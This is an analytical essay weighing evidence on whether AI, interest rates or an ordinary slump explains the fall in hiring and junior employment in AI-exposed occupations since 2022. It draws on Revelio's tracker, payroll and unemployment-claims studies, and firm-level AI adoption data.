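Revelio started a monthly AI Labor Market Tracker in July 2026, and Zweig presented it on CNBC. It compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, and measures how the difference between them has changed since October 2022. In July, postings for the most exposed occupations were down 40% relative to the least exposed. The fall was heavily concentrated in junior jobs.

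This gap is much larger than the one in the August 2025 figures, where postings for exposed jobs ended up about 10% lower than for other jobs at entry level and 13% lower above entry level. The tracker leaves out the middle three-fifths of occupations, so it would show a wider gap even with the same data. It also starts three months earlier and runs a year longer.

By the September edition the gap had narrowed to 29%, according to Revelio Labs. That means postings in the most exposed occupations rose by about 18% relative to the least exposed in two months. AI didn't become less capable over the summer, so part of the gap must depend on things that can change quickly, such as business conditions, or on revisions to the data.

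Official figures for October also point to a recovery in office hiring. Irwin reports that finance and professional services led an increase in job openings, and the overall openings rate reached 4.6%, the highest since May 2024. The figures are by industry, so a bank's opening for a security guard counts the same as one for an analyst. In Revelio's own count, however, active postings fell that month.

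The tracker shows a far smaller difference in employment. In the July edition, headcount in the most exposed occupations had grown about 4% less than in the least exposed since ChatGPT's release, according to Revelio Labs' account of Zweig's interview. For example, if headcount had grown by 5% in the least exposed occupations, it would have grown by about 1% in the most exposed. The headline figures for September don't include an update. Younger workers in exposed occupations fared worse than older ones.

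A 40% gap in postings would normally lead to a larger gap in headcount than Revelio found. For example, an occupation with 1,000 workers might usually hire 200 people a year and lose 200. If hiring fell by 40% and departures stayed the same, it would hire 120 people and end the year with 920 workers. That is an 8% loss in one year, twice the gap Revelio found after more than three years.

Several things could explain the difference. Workers in exposed occupations may have become more reluctant to leave, as workers across the economy did in 2023. Many of the missing postings might never have led to a hire, since it now takes many advertisements to fill one job. The postings gap may also have been small for most of the period, leaving headcount little time to respond. In any case, the postings figure greatly overstates how many jobs have been lost. It is a better measure of how hard it is to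 enter an exposed occupation, which affects graduates more than people who already work in one.

Headcount at companies that have adopted AI grew 27% more than at other companies after October 2022. The difference was 31% for senior staff and 6% for junior staff. Revelio Labs notes that these adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI. Identifying adopters by their job advertisements also favours growing companies, since a company that has stopped hiring is unlikely to count as an adopter.

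## Whether AI caused the fall in hiring

### Zweig's explanation

Zweig is known for the explanation that employers hire fewer juniors in exposed jobs mainly because managers expect AI to do the work, and much less because it already does. The clearest statement of this comes from Azeem Azhar, a technology podcast host, who wrote it in his introduction to an interview with Zweig. The interview probably took place after August 2025, because one chapter takes its title from a Stanford study that came out that month.

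Zweig made parts of the argument in *AI Slop, Supply & the Search Process*, an interview with the recruitment podcasters Joel Cheesman and Chad Sowash from around 1 September 2026. Asked about an advertisement for an AI-related job, he called job postings "anticipatory" because they reflect what an employer expects to need. The question was not about missing junior jobs. He also thought students were abandoning computer science because they expect AI to automate it, though he described this as partly conjecture and thought the students were overreacting. He was sceptical about attributing layoffs to AI. He said technology firms were laying off fewer people than their historical average, and that blaming AI had been fashionable for a while because it made a company look efficient.

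In the same interview he gave a second reason for low hiring, which was that candidates now use AI to send out huge numbers of applications, so employers struggle to tell who is good and fewer postings lead to a hire. AI would then be weakening hiring without doing anyone's job. However, this doesn't explain why postings fell further in exposed occupations than in others, and the number of postings needed per hire was already rising before ChatGPT.

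Zweig doesn't seem to have changed his mind since 2023. That year he talked to CNN about who held the exposed jobs and how jobs change, and he doesn't appear to have offered a cause for falling hiring in 2023 or 2024. He has since added the argument about expectations. He still thinks that jobs mostly change from within, and he is optimistic that AI won't cause a big rise in unemployment. In its account of his CNBC interview on 28 July 2026, Revelio Labs also cautions that the falling share of highly exposed postings doesn't prove that AI has replaced the work.

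Revelio Labs was less cautious in its July 2026 tracker. It wrote that firms were reducing hiring in exposed occupations "whether they have deployed any AI tools or not", and called this one of the most established effects of AI. But its figures on postings compare occupations without separating employers that use AI from those that don't. They show that exposed occupations did worse, which several other explanations also predict.

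### What else changed in 2022

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and raised them more steeply than it had in four decades. Postings for software developers peaked at about the same time and then fell sharply, probably because technology firms had overhired during the pandemic.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, by M. R. Frank and four co-authors including Revelio's Simon, suggests two further causes. From 2022, American firms had to spread the tax deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it all at once, which made developers more expensive in the short run. Remote work had also changed which junior jobs were practical. Frank and the others present the tax rule only as a hypothesis, and they don't say which cause mattered most.

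All of these affected office jobs, especially in technology, and these jobs also score high for AI exposure. Hiring for exposed jobs would probably have been weak in 2023 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Revelio Labs accepted in August 2025 that AI didn't explain the whole fall in entry-level demand. Among the industries that hire the most graduates, technology had made the deepest cut over the previous year, about 25%.

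### How an event study works

An event study follows the gap between more and less exposed jobs, period by period, before and after a dated event. Revelio's tracker estimates roughly this equation:

log(postings) = occupation effect + month effect + (gap in that month × exposed).

"Exposed" is 1 for the most exposed occupations and 0 for the least exposed. The occupation effect removes permanent differences between occupations, such as employers always advertising for more nurses than actuaries. The month effect removes anything that affects all occupations equally, including a general slump. This leaves a separate gap between the most and least exposed occupations for each month, measured relative to October 2022.

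This doesn't remove the effect of a shock that hits exposed jobs harder than others, as the shocks in 2022 probably did. Economists therefore check for a pre-trend, a gap that was already opening before the event. In this hypothetical example, postings in both groups equal 100 in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release.

| | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
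| **Q3 2021** | 115 | 105 | +10 |
| **Q1 2022** | 110 | 105 | +5 |
| **Q3 2022** | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Q1 2023** | 90 | 95 | −5 |
| **Q3 2023** | 80 | 90 | −10 |

Over the last year of the table, exposed postings fell by 20% and the others by 10%. Exposed jobs had also lost 10 points relative to the others the year before, so the earlier trend is enough to explain the extra 10-point fall without ChatGPT. If the gap between the two groups had been zero throughout 2021 and 2022, ChatGPT would be a much more likely cause. If the earlier trend had been the same but the gap had reached −25 by the end, 15 points would be unexplained, assuming that the trend would have continued.

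Passing the test doesn't prove that AI caused the fall either, because interest rates can take months to affect hiring, and their effect could have first appeared just after ChatGPT came out.

### Evidence that the decline began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025, which list each claimant's state and last occupation. They divided claims by employment to estimate the chance that someone in an occupation is claiming benefits. This risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed occupations. The gap widened during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, then shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 onwards.

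The risk in the most exposed occupations rose before ChatGPT and levelled off afterwards. If chatbots had been gradually replacing people, the risk should have kept rising. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, came out in June 2022, but it can't explain why the risk also rose before ChatGPT for office and legal staff.

Frank and colleagues then tested interest rates as an explanation. Exposed jobs seemed to suffer a large setback after ChatGPT's release when the model left out rates, but the setback was no longer statistically significant once they let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate. This shows that a study could easily mistake one cause for the other. It is weaker evidence that rates were the real cause, because they rose steeply only once in those years, so anything else that began in 2022 and lasted would fit the data about as well.

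Unemployment claims also miss many of the recent graduates at the centre of the dispute, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million Revelio profiles to study graduates instead. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. But they also took a smaller share of well-paid jobs in general, so the shortfall may have had little to do with AI exposure.

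Job postings from another company, Lightcast, show similar timing. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by three New York Fed researchers, reports an event study covering 2018 to 2025. The researchers scored exposure partly by how people use the chatbot Claude. They found that the gap between more and less exposed occupations began to open before 2022, showed no clear break after ChatGPT's release and stopped growing after 2023. They concluded that AI may be contributing to the slowdown but isn't the main cause.

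The levelling-off counts against the idea that AI gradually replaced workers. It is less of a problem for Zweig's explanation, because managers could have made a single round of cuts when they first saw what chatbots could do. The early start of the fall in hiring is a problem for both explanations.

The New York Fed researchers also found that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, whereas in Revelio's tracker the fall is mostly in junior jobs. The two analyses use different postings and different exposure scores, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, the claim that employers are advertising fewer junior jobs because of AI is weakly supported.

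### Evidence that young workers fell behind afterwards

Payroll records give a different picture. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the headline result:

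0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace.

The shortfall was still growing in July 2025, when it reached 15%. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people, since departures have fallen too. Young workers' employment has fallen most in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task outright, and shows no similar decline where people mostly use it to help with their work.

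Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations made little difference. Interest rates also seemed to matter little. The jobs most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Controlling for that sensitivity narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it could easily miss the effect of higher rates on software companies.

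Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. If employers became less willing to hire recent graduates for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, the estimates that control for education are better. But AI is good at textbook knowledge, so controlling for education may also remove some of AI's real effect.

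In the payroll data, the decline also began before ChatGPT's release. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then began to lose ground. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, they were roughly back where they started. They then lost about another 17 points, and were still losing ground after interest rates had started to come down. If the decline had only been the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level. The further decline is the best reason to doubt that an ordinary slump explains everything, though this assumes that the pre-pandemic level was normal.

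The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller estimate is consistent with no gap. ADP's sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI caused them.

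Frank and colleagues reply that the Stanford gap is a widening trend, not a sudden drop in November 2022. That is a fair objection to blaming ChatGPT's release, but it doesn't count against AI as the cause. They themselves note that the length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. An effect of AI should therefore build up over time rather than appear all at once when ChatGPT was released.

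A Census Bureau study, *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), does find that hires of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI. Tucker used government records that link workers to employers, and compared industries within each state by AI exposure. Employment of this age group in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% over the next ten quarters but was stable in less exposed industries.

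The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young workers to divide by. If an industry goes from 100 hires and 1,000 young workers to 88 hires and 880 young workers, its hiring rate stays at 10%. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment, but finds no evidence that they explain the sudden drop in hires. Some of the estimates also show earlier shifts, around the start of the pandemic.

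The speed of the drop is evidence against the view that AI was already doing the work, because few employers could have reorganised junior jobs around ChatGPT within a few months of its release. A change in employers' expectations, or something unrelated that happened that winter, would better explain an immediate fall.

### How firms that adopt AI can grow while exposed jobs decline

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* that the firms that spent the most on AI grew. If AI were replacing workers, those firms might be expected to shrink. The researchers linked payment records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, to Revelio's workforce data for 21,559 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

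Among the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, headcount was 10.2% higher over the two years after adoption than expected from the comparison firms. Entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The other adopters showed no detectable change. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, says that the top third initially spent only about $30 per employee a month and that the growth took 6 to 12 months to appear.

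That title claims too much, because a study of firms that buy AI can't measure job losses at other firms. Suppose adopters employ 100 customer service agents and other firms employ 900. If the adopters expand to 110 and the others cut back to 850, the total falls by 4%, to 960, even though the adopters grew. Revelio would attribute the cuts to what the other firms expect from AI. But those firms could also be short of business in an ordinary slump, or losing customers to the adopters. In the last case, AI would be eliminating jobs at firms that don't use it.

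Selection could explain some of the growth too. Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing than other firms, so Kharazian and colleagues compared them with firms in the same sector that hadn't yet adopted AI but later did so at a similar intensity. This accounts for most of the difference between firms that buy AI and firms that never do, but not for why a firm buys it at a particular time. A start-up that has just raised money may buy coding tools and hire engineers with the same funds, and the tools would then seem to have caused the hiring. Venture-backed firms are especially likely to adopt AI, and the gains were mostly in the information sector, so this could explain a large part of the 10%.

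Zweig told Cheesman and Sowash that the study controls for selection. He concluded, at least for now, that young workers' troubles aren't the result of "displacement because of adoption". The study supports only the narrower claim that heavy adopters among Ramp's customers didn't shrink. But according to Frank and colleagues, earlier work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from 2023, although junior employment as a whole had begun to flatten in mid-2022. Revelio's tracker uses Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's method of identifying adopters.

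### Anticipation or an ordinary slump

Employers' anticipation of AI and an economic slump both reduce hiring before AI has replaced anyone. Both also hurt young people most, because people without a job depend on new openings. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes this point about the general slowdown, which harms young workers' prospects well beyond the industries most affected by AI.

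| | Anticipation | Ordinary slump |
|---|---|---|
| **When the gap opens** | Late 2022 or after, once managers have seen what chatbots can do | Early 2022, as rates rise and the hiring boom ends |
| **Who cuts hiring** | Employers that expect the most from AI, whether or not they have bought it | Employers that overhired or rely on cheap borrowing |
| **When business recovers** | The gap stays open, or widens as AI improves | The gap closes |

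The timing suggests that a slump started the decline. The evidence on recovery is mixed. The Stanford gap was still widening in June 2026, but Revelio's gap in job postings narrowed over the summer, probably too quickly to have been caused by a change in managers' expectations of AI.

The most direct test of Zweig's explanation is an experiment that Frank and colleagues cite. Researchers showed a randomly chosen group of employers evidence of what AI could do. The employers had underestimated how much white-collar work it could automate, and they raised their estimates. But they didn't change their hiring plans, and they expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more training. If higher expectations of AI were enough to make managers stop hiring, these employers should have planned to hire at least somewhat less. The experiment is evidence against the anticipation effect but doesn't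 rule it out, because managers may act differently when they have a real vacancy and a budget to meet.

On this evidence, an ordinary slump probably started the decline in exposed jobs, and AI probably accounts for some of the later losses among the youngest workers. Nobody has yet separated the effect of managers' expectations about AI from the effect of AI actually taking over work, and this gets harder as the tools improve. A manager who left a junior post empty in 2023 because AI might soon do the work may now be using AI to do it. To test Zweig's explanation properly, researchers would need to ask managers what they expect from AI before they cut hiring, then track hiring and AI use at the same firms.
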